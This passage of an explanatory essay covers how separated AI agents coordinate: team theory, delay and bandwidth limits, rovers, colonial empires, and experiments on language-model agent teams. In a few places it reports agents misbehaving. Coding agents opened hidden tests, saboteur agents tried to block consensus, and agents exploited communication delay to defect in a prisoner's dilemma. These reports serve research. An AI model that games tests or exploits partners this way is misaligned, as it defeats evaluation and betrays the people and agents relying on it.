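messages, each of which can be as short as two bits. The number doesn't depend on how much evidence the agents have. For N agents it is on the order of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message has to cross between any two of them.

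To agree within 0.1 with 90% probability, two agents need on the order of 1,000 messages. The constant factor is unknown, but exactly 1,000 messages would take 100 seconds between Frankfurt and Singapore, and almost nine days between Earth and Mars at a typical distance. The agents could instead send each other all their evidence at once. Over a link of five megabits per second, 100 gigabytes would reach Mars in less than two days, but two terabytes would take 37 days. Long delays and high bandwidth therefore favor sending everything, while large amounts of evidence favor short messages.

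Real agents may be much worse at reaching agreement than ideal ones. Aaronson points out that if Bob puts a probability at 5% and Alice then tells him that she puts it at 90%, she should expect him, on average, to move to 90%. People rarely do this. He also gives a method by which agents with limited computing power could imitate perfect reasoners, but accepts that it isn't practical, because its running time grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion in this example.

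Agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. Reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even when a short, well-designed exchange would be enough. The guaranteed value of the action they agree on also falls exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

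Much of the debate about Aumann's theorem concerns the common prior, since people have different genes and upbringings. A common prior is more plausible for AIs with identical weights, though a language model's answers needn't follow the rules of probability. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so two agents could agree exactly on how likely the canal is to close and still compete for the last place on a ship going through it.

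## What does delay cost agents that already share a goal?

Two agents deciding who gets the last place on a ship can get the booking wrong even if both care only about the company's profit, because each knows something that the other doesn't.

Say a company's agents in Frankfurt and Singapore each have one container that could take the only available place on a ship. Each container is equally likely to be worth $10,000 or $4,000 to the company if it sails, and each agent knows only the value of its own. If both agents book, the shipping line cancels both bookings. If they had time to exchange values, they would send the more valuable container and earn $8,500 on average. If bookings close before a message can get from one agent to the other, the best they can do is agree in advance that one of them always books, which earns an average of $7,000. If each booked only when its own container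 was worth $10,000, they would average $5,000, because half the time both would book or neither would.

Delay therefore costs the company $1,500 per ship, even though the agents have the same goal. A one-bit message would recover the full amount, because Frankfurt could book if its container was worth $10,000 and otherwise tell Singapore to book. Waiting for that message is worthwhile if it costs less than $1,500.

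### Team theory

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for problems like this. A team is a group whose members share one payoff but see different things and choose different actions. If member i observes yᵢ and follows the rule γᵢ, its action is uᵢ = γᵢ(yᵢ). The team looks for the set of rules with the highest expected payoff.

In this theory, a set of rules is "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve the result by changing only their own rule, and "team optimal" if no other set of rules does better. Suppose Frankfurt's containers are worth $1,000 more on average than Singapore's, but the sites follow the rule "Singapore always books". If Frankfurt alone changes its rule, some bookings clash, and if Singapore alone changes, the ship sometimes sails with an empty place. The rule is therefore person-by-person optimal, but the company would gain if Frankfurt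 always booked instead. Agents that improve their own behaviour one at a time can get stuck with a rule like this.

Marschak and Radner's theory assumes that no member's actions affect what the others observe. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) reports that researchers have successfully applied it to changing systems whose controllers share their information one step late. Extending it to longer delays remains difficult.

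### Witsenhausen's counterexample

*A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) uses an example with only two agents and two decisions to show how much harder a team's problem becomes when one agent's action changes what another sees.

Let x be an imbalance in stock between two regions, which varies randomly around zero with standard deviation σ. The first agent sees x exactly and can shift it by u₁, but shifting is expensive. The second agent can then remove any amount u₂ for free, but sees only a noisy reading of what the first agent left. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The company's cost is

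k²u₁² + (x + u₁ − u₂)²,

where k sets the price of the first agent's effort. If the first agent could tell the second the exact value of x, the second would remove the whole imbalance and the cost would be zero. All the cost comes from the missing message.

When a single controller remembers everything it has seen, the best rule for this type of problem is linear, meaning here that each action is proportional to the reading. Many engineers expected the same for two controllers. In the standard test case that the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho reviewed, with σ = 5 and k = 0.2, the best pair of linear rules has a loss of 0.96, while Witsenhausen's alternative has a loss of 0.4042. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first agent uses its action as a message by moving every positive imbalance to exactly +5 and every negative one to exactly −5. If the second agent then reads 4.3, the true value is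 almost certainly +5, so the second agent removes about 5.

How much agents lose by being separated therefore depends partly on how cleverly they use what they can see of each other's work. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) studied variations of the problem with limited noise and found that rounding rules like these can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. They also argue that the main difficulty remains when the agents can communicate over a separate channel.

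Nobody has found an exact formula for the best rules in the standard test case, and there may be none of the usual kind. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) derives the conditions under which linear rules are best. For σ = 5, k must be at least about 1.98, nearly ten times its value in the test case. Lu and Li also prove that below this boundary, no function from a very broad class exactly describes the first agent's best rule. Approximations can still work well. Ho describes a search that found a strategy 30 times simpler than the best one known, which performed no more than 5% worse.

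### Planning before the agents separate

Before its members separate, a team can also plan what each should do after anything they might see. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) establishes how hard it is to find the best such plan. In the paper's model, the agents send no messages. At every step, each agent receives its own observation and picks an action, and the team receives a reward that depends on the state of the world and everyone's actions.

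An agent's plan lists an action for every sequence of observations it might see. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a five-step plan has 62 entries, and there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible plans. A single agent can avoid searching them all by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action for each sequence separately. With two agents, the Frankfurt agent's best action after seeing a strike depends on what the Singapore agent would do after every sequence it might have seen. The Singapore agent's choices depend on the Frankfurt agent's in the same way, so the two complete plans have to be chosen together.

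Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No computer, however intelligent its software, can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

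The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, in which only some types of tile may lie next to each other. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square of the floor and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same but the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if the corner has the wrong tile. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole floor. On a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, revealing the two positions takes only 40 steps, but the tiling has over a million tiles.

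If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would need only two tiles that fit together. More generally, *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that when messages are free and instant, a team can do no better than have every agent report every observation. Any plan that involves silence or lying has an equally good counterpart with full reporting, because agents that have all the observations can work out what they would have done with fewer. After each report, all the agents have the same history, so each can calculate the best joint action and carry out its own part, as if the team were a single agent.

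The table gives the difficulty of finding the best plan.

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free, instant messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Together they see part of it | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Free, instant messages make the team's planning problem exactly as hard as a single agent's, which is P-complete if the agent sees everything and PSPACE-complete if it doesn't. A computer can solve P-complete problems in a time that grows as a power of their size. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory but probably take exponential time.

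These are worst cases, and many real problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies some that a computer can solve quickly, such as certain problems in which each agent moves towards a goal without affecting the others' movements or observations. But it finds that allowing messages with a cost doesn't lower the worst-case difficulty of any type of problem it studies.

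Agents with costly messages therefore need a way to decide when to speak. STEAM, a teamwork program from the 1990s, has an agent report that the team has reached a goal if

(chance of a mistake without the message) × (cost of the mistake) > (cost of the message).

When Frankfurt has found the missing pumps and there is a 30% chance that Singapore will spend $2,000 on a pointless search, a message is worth sending if it costs less than $600 (30% of $2,000). This test is quick but doesn't always give the best policy. For slow links, the message's cost should include any loss from waiting for it.

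### Central command or local discretion?

A simpler model shows how much delay central command can tolerate. Suppose the right action depends on a quantity that drifts randomly around an average, such as demand for pumps in Singapore. Its correlation time, T, measures how slowly it drifts. The correlation between its values at two times τ apart is exp(−τ/T), so a reading of age τ is nearly as good as a new one if τ is much shorter than T.

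A centre in Frankfurt sees the quantity perfectly but late. Its best guess leaves an average squared error, as a share of the quantity's normal variance, of

1 − exp(−2τ/T).

An agent in Singapore sees the quantity at once but less accurately, perhaps because it has worse software or less data from elsewhere. Its relative error is q. Central command gives the smaller error only if

τ < −(T/2) ln(1 − q).

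For q = 0.2, the limit is about 0.11T. The centre can be at most 0.11 seconds late if the quantity changes in about a second, and 2.7 hours late if it changes in about a day.

The delay τ is the total time from observation to action. A report has to reach the centre and an order has to come back, so τ is at least one round trip. The table gives the shortest correlation time at which command has the smaller error.

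| Link | Round trip | Local error of 20% | Local error of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt to Singapore | 0.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Earth to Moon | 2.6 seconds | 23 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Earth to Mars (typical) | 25 minutes | 3.7 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Earth to Neptune | 8 hours | 3 days | 23 hours |
| London to Calcutta by sail | About 1 year | 9 years | 2.9 years |

On Earth, a centre with better judgement could direct almost anything that takes more than a few seconds to change, but fast trading and reflexes would have to be handled locally.

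The agents can also share the work. Suppose the centre sends its late but accurate readings to Singapore instead of sending orders, and the agent there combines them with what it sees. If the late reading alone has a relative error of d, and the local agent's measurement errors are independent of it, the combined error is

1 / (1/d + 1/q − 1).

When d and q are both 0.2, the combined error is only 0.11. A local agent that receives the centre's readings and can use them properly never has a larger error than the centre. Central command is therefore justified only if the local agent can't process what the centre knows, or if several agents' actions have to fit together, as with the two bookings for one place on a ship.

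A central program can keep agents' actions compatible without choosing all of them. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of robot arms run by language models. Each arm chose its own action and reported it, along with any limits the action placed on the other arms. A central program checked the reports against fixed rules and stopped any arms whose actions conflicted. On a sorting task in a confined space, these teams succeeded about as often as teams that negotiated in ordinary language, but used less than one seventieth of the communication.

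The model of command and discretion leaves out sudden events. An agent with old information can still make a reasonable guess about demand that changes gradually, but a canal closes all at once, so an old report that it was open may be worthless. Any agent that might face such an event needs some authority to act alone, even if the centre normally makes the decisions.

### How much bandwidth does remote control need?

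The centre also needs enough bandwidth, but often surprisingly little. Consider a system whose errors grow by a factor of a at every step unless someone corrects them:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ.

The data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved in several forms around 2000, states that a remote controller can stabilise this system only if the link carries more than

log₂ |a|

bits per step. If the system has several independent directions in which errors grow, the controller needs the sum of their rates. Directions in which errors shrink by themselves need no bits.

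Suppose the controller knows that x lies in an interval of width 1. Errors grow by a factor of a at each step, so after one step the interval has width a. A message of R bits can identify which of 2ᴿ equal parts contains x, which reduces the width to a/2ᴿ. The uncertainty therefore shrinks only if 2ᴿ is larger than a. If errors double at every step, the controller needs more than one bit per step, and if they triple, it needs more than about 1.58.

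For example, when a light one-metre rod with a weight at the top starts to fall, its tilt eventually doubles about every 0.22 seconds. The theorem therefore requires just over 4.5 bits per second to balance the rod, far less than an old telephone modem could carry.

Delay is a much bigger problem than limited bandwidth. If the pole starts at rest with a tilt of a hundredth of a degree, a controller on the other side of the world waits 0.2 seconds before its first correction takes effect, and by then the tilt has grown by about a fifth. For a controller on the Moon, the wait is 2.6 seconds and the tilt reaches about 17 degrees. Even a laser link with a hundred million times the required bandwidth would make no difference. In theory, a constant delay doesn't raise the minimum bandwidth needed for stability, because "stable" means only that errors stay within some limit. On a real machine, that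 limit may be so large that the pole hits the floor first. A local controller therefore has to balance the pole, though a controller on the Moon can still send instructions about where to carry it next.

### How Earth and Mars rovers divide the work

NASA's Mars rovers are a practical example of how delay affects agents with no competing interests. A team on Earth normally sends a rover a plan for a whole Martian day. The rover carries it out and sends back pictures and measurements through orbiting spacecraft. The team uses this data to make the next plan.

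This makes the working delay about a day, much longer than a signal's round trip of 6 to 44 minutes. If the rover's own judgement had a relative error of 20%, then under the model, people on Earth would control only things that change over more than about nine days. The work is divided roughly this way in practice. People choose the scientific goals and the general route, since rocks and hills stay put for years, while the rover has to detect wheel slip itself because it can start within seconds.

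A rover has to land on Mars without real-time help from Earth. When Curiosity landed in 2012, it took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, while its signals took 14 minutes to reach Earth. By the time engineers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the surface for about seven minutes.

Rovers have made more decisions themselves as their onboard software has improved. Perseverance steers itself around obstacles for much of its driving, and software on Curiosity can choose rocks to study with its laser. The delay hasn't changed, so in the model, q has fallen. People still set the goals and can change the software, so the rovers haven't become independent. The evidence is limited, though, because engineers designed the arrangement around the delay from the beginning, and a rover can't develop goals of its own.

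### What the sailing empires show

The European empires of the age of sail seem to be stronger evidence that distant agents can stay united, because they lasted for centuries even though orders took months to arrive. But the kind of unity they had depends on how much their governors decided for themselves, so the empires may not show that far more capable AIs could stay united across the solar system.

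Governors in Calcutta decided a great deal themselves, because a letter from London often took around six months and the answer to a question might arrive a year after someone asked it. London could set long-term policy and appoint governors, but it couldn't direct a campaign. If the delay is a year and the governor's error is 20%, the model gives London the advantage only on matters that change over nine years or more.

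Spain turned some of this discretion into a formal procedure. Officials in its American colonies could reply to a royal order with "obedezco pero no cumplo", meaning "I obey but do not carry out". They acknowledged the king's authority but suspended the order while they explained why it didn't suit local conditions. This let them hold back orders based on bad information without rebelling. It also let them delay orders they simply disliked, and a king thousands of kilometres away would have found it hard to tell which reason was the real one.

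British India is a clearer case of defiance. In 1784, Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, nevertheless greatly expanded British territory through wars and treaties. The directors of the East India Company objected to the expense and to his disregard for their authority. London could replace him, but by the time he left office in 1805, the Company already held the new territory, and it kept most of it.

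Delay could also do harm when nobody disobeyed. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. The armies outside New Orleans had not heard when they fought a major battle on 8 January, in which the British lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The treaty still needed ratification, so the war had not formally ended, but faster news would probably have prevented the battle.

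We can't infer from such cases how often governors disobeyed, because a dramatic quarrel is more likely to be remembered than years of routine obedience. But the cases do show that the empires were united mainly in the looser senses. Their governors shared a ruler, a legal system and some broad aims, but they and London didn't have the same up-to-date information, and the governors often made their own plans.

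The empires were also harsher tests than a team of identical AIs would be. A governor might want glory, and the East India Company's employees often traded for their own profit. Delay made these private aims easier to pursue, so it is hard to separate the damage done by each. AIs that shared a goal would suffer only the loss from missing information. The empires give little reason to assume that the AIs' goals would stay the same, but that is a separate question. An AI might also need less discretion than a governor had, because a rule book prepared in advance could cover far more situations than a governor's written instructions.

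### Does AI weaken the case for local decisions?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never run an economy efficiently, because people on the spot have much of the knowledge needed for good decisions. A shopkeeper knows which goods are running low, and a shipper knows which lorries are about to leave half empty. Such knowledge is hard to write down and soon out of date, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

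Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens two parts of this case. It can turn more local knowledge into data that a company can send to headquarters, and it lets headquarters process more data at once. They cite Walmart, whose central systems can extract from sales records what only a local shopkeeper might once have known.

They express the second point in a model of a company with N local managers, whose headquarters can process information about K of their businesses. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working alone can get a fraction α of that value without headquarters. Central ownership is better for the company as a whole if

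λ > (N/K) (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 shops and α = 0.5, if headquarters can keep track of 20 shops, central ownership is better when coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than 7.6. If headquarters can keep track of all 100, any factor above 1.5 is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even below these values.

Some companies centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to large retailers' growing share of sales. This fits their argument, but large chains have grown for other reasons too, such as cheaper purchasing.

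They accept that delay still favours local decisions in some settings, including fast trading, combat and work on Mars. (Their figure for the round trip to Mars, 4.3 to 21 minutes, is closer to the one-way delay.) They expect such exceptions to matter less if machines become orders of magnitude faster at transmitting and processing information. Faster processing and more bandwidth would help a centre that is short of either, but the speed of light prevents the delay itself from falling by orders of magnitude.

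AI could also improve local agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, it can move out to local managers. A company could copy its best model to every site, giving each local agent the centre's skill as well as its own fresh information. In the model of command and discretion, this lowers q and shortens the delay that command can tolerate. The company might still be highly centralised in another sense, because one office would choose the model and its goals.

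Faster AI may also make the world change faster. If AI agents set prices and reroute goods in seconds, conditions that used to last a day may last only a minute. With q = 0.2, that would reduce the longest tolerable delay from 2.7 hours to about 7 seconds. A centre anywhere on Earth could still meet that limit, but one on Mars could not.

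## How well do today's AI agents coordinate by message?

Team theory assumes that each agent knows what to report and makes the best use of what it receives. Agents built on language models often fail at both, even with almost no delay between them.

Researchers seem to have tested teams of these agents only on shared machines, through one provider's servers or in simulation, never at sites deliberately placed far apart. The results therefore measure the effects of writing, reading and understanding messages, but not the effects of distance. They probably still apply to teams spread over the Earth, because writing a message takes much longer than transmitting it. At 100 tokens a second, an agent needs five seconds to write a 500-token message, which then reaches the other side of the world in a tenth of a second.

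### How messaging grows with the team

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged the messages and files that teams of coding agents exchanged in 1,902 runs. Every agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most runs had one to eight agents, and some had sixteen. The teams wrote short Python programs, and a run succeeded only if the program passed every test.

The researchers used two main tasks. In the "distributed" task, they split the specification of one function into four parts and divided these among the agents, who had to pool their knowledge. In the "chained" task, each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps of a calculation, and agents with neighbouring steps had to agree on what to hand over.

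If each of n agents writes once to every other, they send n(n − 1) messages, which is 2 for a pair and 56 for a team of eight. The teams' message counts came close to this quadratic growth. In one set of runs on the distributed task, pairs sent an average of 6.1 messages, teams of four sent 28.5 and teams of eight sent 71.3. On the chained task, the number of messages grew roughly as n to the power 1.92.

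Much of this growth came from introductions. In teams of two, each agent sent the other about three messages, but in teams of eight, each agent sent each teammate only 1.27 on average. Most agents that wrote to each other at all first did so early, and then a few of them kept writing. Overstaffing also added messages. The distributed task had only four parts, so four agents in a team of eight had nothing to contribute. Those four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

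The number of messages stopped growing in the largest teams. On a calculation with sixteen steps, teams of four sent 21 messages, and teams of eight and sixteen each sent 47. The largest teams had mostly switched to broadcasts, which go to everyone at once.

An agent that broadcasts a message writes it only once, but every recipient still has to read it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts sending m tokens to one agent as about 2m tokens of processing, because one agent writes them and another reads them. By the same count, a broadcast to fifteen colleagues takes 16m. Each agent can also read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. An agent with a window of 200,000 tokens can combine at most 400 messages of 500 tokens each.

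A much larger group could not rely on every agent writing to all the others. If each of 1,000 agents wrote once to every other, they would send 999,000 messages. Each agent would receive 999, more than twice as many as fit in a window of that size. Most agents would have to deal with only a few others, or read summaries instead of the original messages.

Small teams of agents may use tokens most efficiently. In tests of agents that build web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Total use kept rising as teams grew, and beyond that size use per agent rose too.

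### What teams look like when they organise themselves

Destefanis and Aste let any agent message any other, to see which structures the teams would choose. They counted two agents as partners if one had sent the other at least two messages. In teams of eight, the average agent had 5.5 partners out of 7 on the distributed task, but only 3.0 on the chained task. On the sixteen-step calculation, agents in teams of sixteen averaged 0.28 partners out of 15, because they used broadcasts and files instead. The structure depended on the work. This is encouraging for separated sites, because if a job divides into steps, most agents need little private contact with most of the others.

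No team developed a central hub, even when the researchers told one agent that it was the coordinator. In a later set of runs, two agents held contradictory rules and the team had to settle which was right. Teams with a named coordinator succeeded in 69 of 93 runs, and teams without one in 69 of 91. But the coordinator had no power to block messages or overrule other agents, so the experiment is only weak evidence about real central command.

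Splitting a task between agents can cause errors even when messages arrive without delay. In one test, agents wrote an eight-step program for calculating invoices that had to leave the tax unrounded in step 7 and round every figure in step 8. Teams of two and four, in which one agent owned both steps, succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In teams of eight, each step had a different owner, and all ten runs failed because of errors in when to round, even though the agents had discussed rounding every time. A company that divides work between Frankfurt and Singapore could have the same problem over a perfect link. It could avoid the problem by keeping closely connected steps at one site or making one agent responsible for how they fit together.

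Teams can also coordinate through shared files, which one agent writes once and many others can read. Teams of eight that were required to use shared files wrote 42% fewer tokens on the distributed task. On the chained task they wrote about 10% more, because each step's output already passed through a file and the requirement only added more files. Between distant sites, shared files bring back the problem of out-of-date copies.

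Single runs of such teams are poor evidence. The researchers ran many conditions twice with identical instructions, and one condition averaged 31.4 messages the first time and 2.0 the second. The agents also opened the hidden tests in 234 runs of the main experiment. The researchers then repeated the most important conditions in 244 runs with decoys in place of the tests, and the results on coordinators and shared files held up.

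### When does a team beat a single agent?

The coding experiments compared teams with each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared them with agents working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Teams came in four kinds:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their results.
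- Centralised teams had one agent that assigned work and checked it.
- Decentralised teams debated as equals.
- Hybrid teams had a central agent and some direct contact between the others.

Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each team member had a smaller budget. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change from that score for the best and worst kinds of team.

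| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Financial analysis gained most because the work is easy to divide, with one agent reading company filings while another reads the news. Crafting is a chain of short steps, and a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting job was needed, and spent much of its budget on messages.

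Teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the study's most reliable statistical result, though the office work in the table is a partial exception. The study used models from 2025. Newer models will succeed more than 45% of the time on many more tasks, so teams may keep their advantage only on harder ones.

The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out a main reason to use several sites, which is that they have more computing power together than any one has alone. A team that wastes half its effort on messages may still be worthwhile if it has ten times as many chips.

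Communication added many steps. A single agent averaged 7 turns per task and a centralised team 28, with about 11 messages between agents. If the agents had to wait for a reply to each message, the waits would add about 2 seconds per task between sites on opposite sides of the Earth, and about 4.5 hours between Earth and Mars. Independent agents would lose no time, since they exchange no messages while they work. But they were the least successful, at least when nobody checked or compared their work before combining it. They solved 37% of tasks on average, while single agents, centralised teams and decentralised teams solved 46% to 48%.

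### Can language-model agents agree on a number?

Machines can provably reach consensus if messages arrive on time and few enough machines are faulty. Two experiments tested whether language-model agents do so in practice, under conditions much easier than those between distant sites.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the team to settle on one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice to all the others and voted on whether to stop. The simulation delivered every message on time. The agents ran on two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and worked in teams of 4, 8 or 16.

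With no saboteurs, teams agreed on a valid number in only 41.6% of runs. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in teams of 4 to 33.3% in teams of 16. Most failed teams ran out of time after 50 rounds rather than settling on a wrong answer. Suspicion caused some of the failures. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention that saboteurs might exist, and in 59.1% when they did.

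Yet a simple program would have succeeded every time. If every agent adopts the lowest number proposed in the first round, they all agree by the second. The agents failed because they had no such rule and didn't work one out together.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) shows how much a fixed rule can help. Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, using Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and added saboteurs that tried to keep the others from agreeing. They assumed messages took almost no time. In one test, a filter removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them.

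| Saboteurs | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the effect is large. The filter helped even without saboteurs, because it left the agents with a narrower range of numbers to choose from. The saboteurs proposed extreme values, which were easy to filter out. The researchers accept that a saboteur could get past the filter by proposing numbers within the range that honest agents propose.

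Stronger models would probably do better in both games, since the larger Qwen model did far better than the smaller one. For important decisions, an operator can let the agents discuss what to do in ordinary language but leave the final vote to a consensus program like those databases use.

### How much can a text message carry?

Language-model agents usually communicate in text, which can carry much less information than their internal states can hold. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The state that passes from one layer of the model to the next might consist of 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits. One state could hold nearly 8,000 times as much information as one token.

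That ratio exaggerates how much information text loses. A model calculates its internal states from its weights and the text it has read, so another copy of the model can rebuild them if it receives all of that text. Sending a one-paragraph summary of a hundred documents loses far more, because the receiver can't recover what the summary leaves out.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) studies how agents choose what to put in a message. In one task, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse sent. If there are two equally likely types, each agent estimates a 50% chance that the order and shipment match, whichever type it sees. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but they can tell whether the types match if they exchange the types themselves. On 60 problems about connectors and other specifications,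 a program that combined the agents' estimates got 44 right, while a model that received the underlying facts got all 60 right.

Another task compared asking a question with sending everything in advance. One agent had an error code, and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. With a limit of 64 tokens on messages, teams using Qwen3.5-27B got all 100 answers right when the first agent sent the code and the second replied with the entry. When the second agent had to send entries without knowing the code, the teams got 74 right, because the longer manuals didn't fit. When a program compressed the manual so that all of it fit, the teams answered all 50 test questions correctly without the first agent having to send the error code.

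Packing the manual also saves time over a long link, because asking a question takes a round trip. A base on Mars that already had the manual could look up the answer instead of waiting 25 minutes for a reply from Earth. A manual with 1,024 yes-or-no entries needs only 1,024 bits, so even a slow radio link could transmit it in a fraction of a second.

But having the data isn't always enough. When Chu and Shen sent a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact form, the receiving model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It needed a higher reasoning-token limit to get all 25. Another model, Gemma-4-E4B, often failed to ask. It never sent the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it did slightly worse than when it didn't have to ask.

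*TeamGym* (2026) also limited message length, to between 32 and 256 tokens. GPT-5.5 reached the limit in about 93% of episodes at 32 tokens but in less than 1% at 256, so 256 tokens were nearly always enough for its messages. With Qwen3-32B, raising the limit did not consistently improve the team's success.

### Sending internal states instead of text

Agents can also exchange internal states directly. The simplest way is to send the cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for each token so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. The receiver then continues as if it had read the text itself. This saves the receiver from reading a long document and the sender from writing a summary one token at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest that such methods could reduce the overhead they measured, because turning reasoning into text sets a minimum on the time and resources that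 teamwork takes.

Sending a model's cache takes much more bandwidth than sending the text. Suppose a large model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. The cache for 10,000 tokens is then 3.3 gigabytes, while the text is about 40 kilobytes. A link of one gigabit per second would send the cache in 26 seconds and the text in less than a millisecond. Over a radio link of five megabits per second to Mars, the cache would take almost an hour and a half to send. Sending the cache can save time within a data centre, but between distant sites it will often be faster to send the text and let the receiver process it again.

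Models also have to be compatible. Two copies of one model can use each other's states directly, but the same numbers represent something different, or nothing at all, in a model with other weights. *J-Comm* (2026) describes a way to translate states between model families. In one test, the method described the sender's states by their 32 strongest scores over a list of 109,566 tokens matched between the two models' vocabularies. It then used those scores to build states in the format of the receiver, a Llama model. The sender passed on 40 positions this way, while agents in the text version of the test could write up to 4,096 tokens.

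Translation of this kind can make the message small again. If each position needs 32 token numbers of 17 bits and 32 scores of 16 bits, the 40 positions take about 42,000 bits, less than the 70,000 that 4,096 tokens of text could take. A distant link could easily carry that. But the receiver gets only a rough description of the sender's states, which people would find much harder to check than text.

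### Experiments with artificial delay

A few studies have added delay on purpose. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had two agents running on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds of game time. Each second, an agent could cooperate or defect. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. An agent that defected alone earned 5. The researchers told each agent only to maximise its own reward.

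Each change of strategy took effect and became visible to the other agent after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. With a 5-second delay, an agent that defected would earn the higher reward for at least 5 seconds before any retaliation took effect. The agents worked this out without being prompted. One took the lack of retaliation as a sign that its partner was patient, and defected again.

Cooperation was most common with no delay, fell sharply with delays of 5 to 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 to 20. The researchers say it recovered because slower retaliation also slows the cycle of revenge, but the short length of the game could also explain it. With a 20-second delay, a defection takes effect after 20 seconds and the response to it after 40, which leaves time for barely one exchange. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because the study used only ten games for each delay and gave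 every agent the same personality. The finding that delay makes cheating more tempting is better supported, because earlier experiments with people found the same thing. However, it applies only to agents with separate interests, not to a team with one goal.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed one message by one second in teams of agents that shared a goal. In a small team with a planner and a coder, the delay grew to about 1.3 seconds on average by the end of the run. In ChatDev, a larger system that imitates a software company, it appeared to grow 59-fold on average, but the median was 6.6-fold, so a few very long runs produced most of that average. Such systems vary a great deal from run to run even without an added delay, so some of the apparent slowdown probably had other causes.

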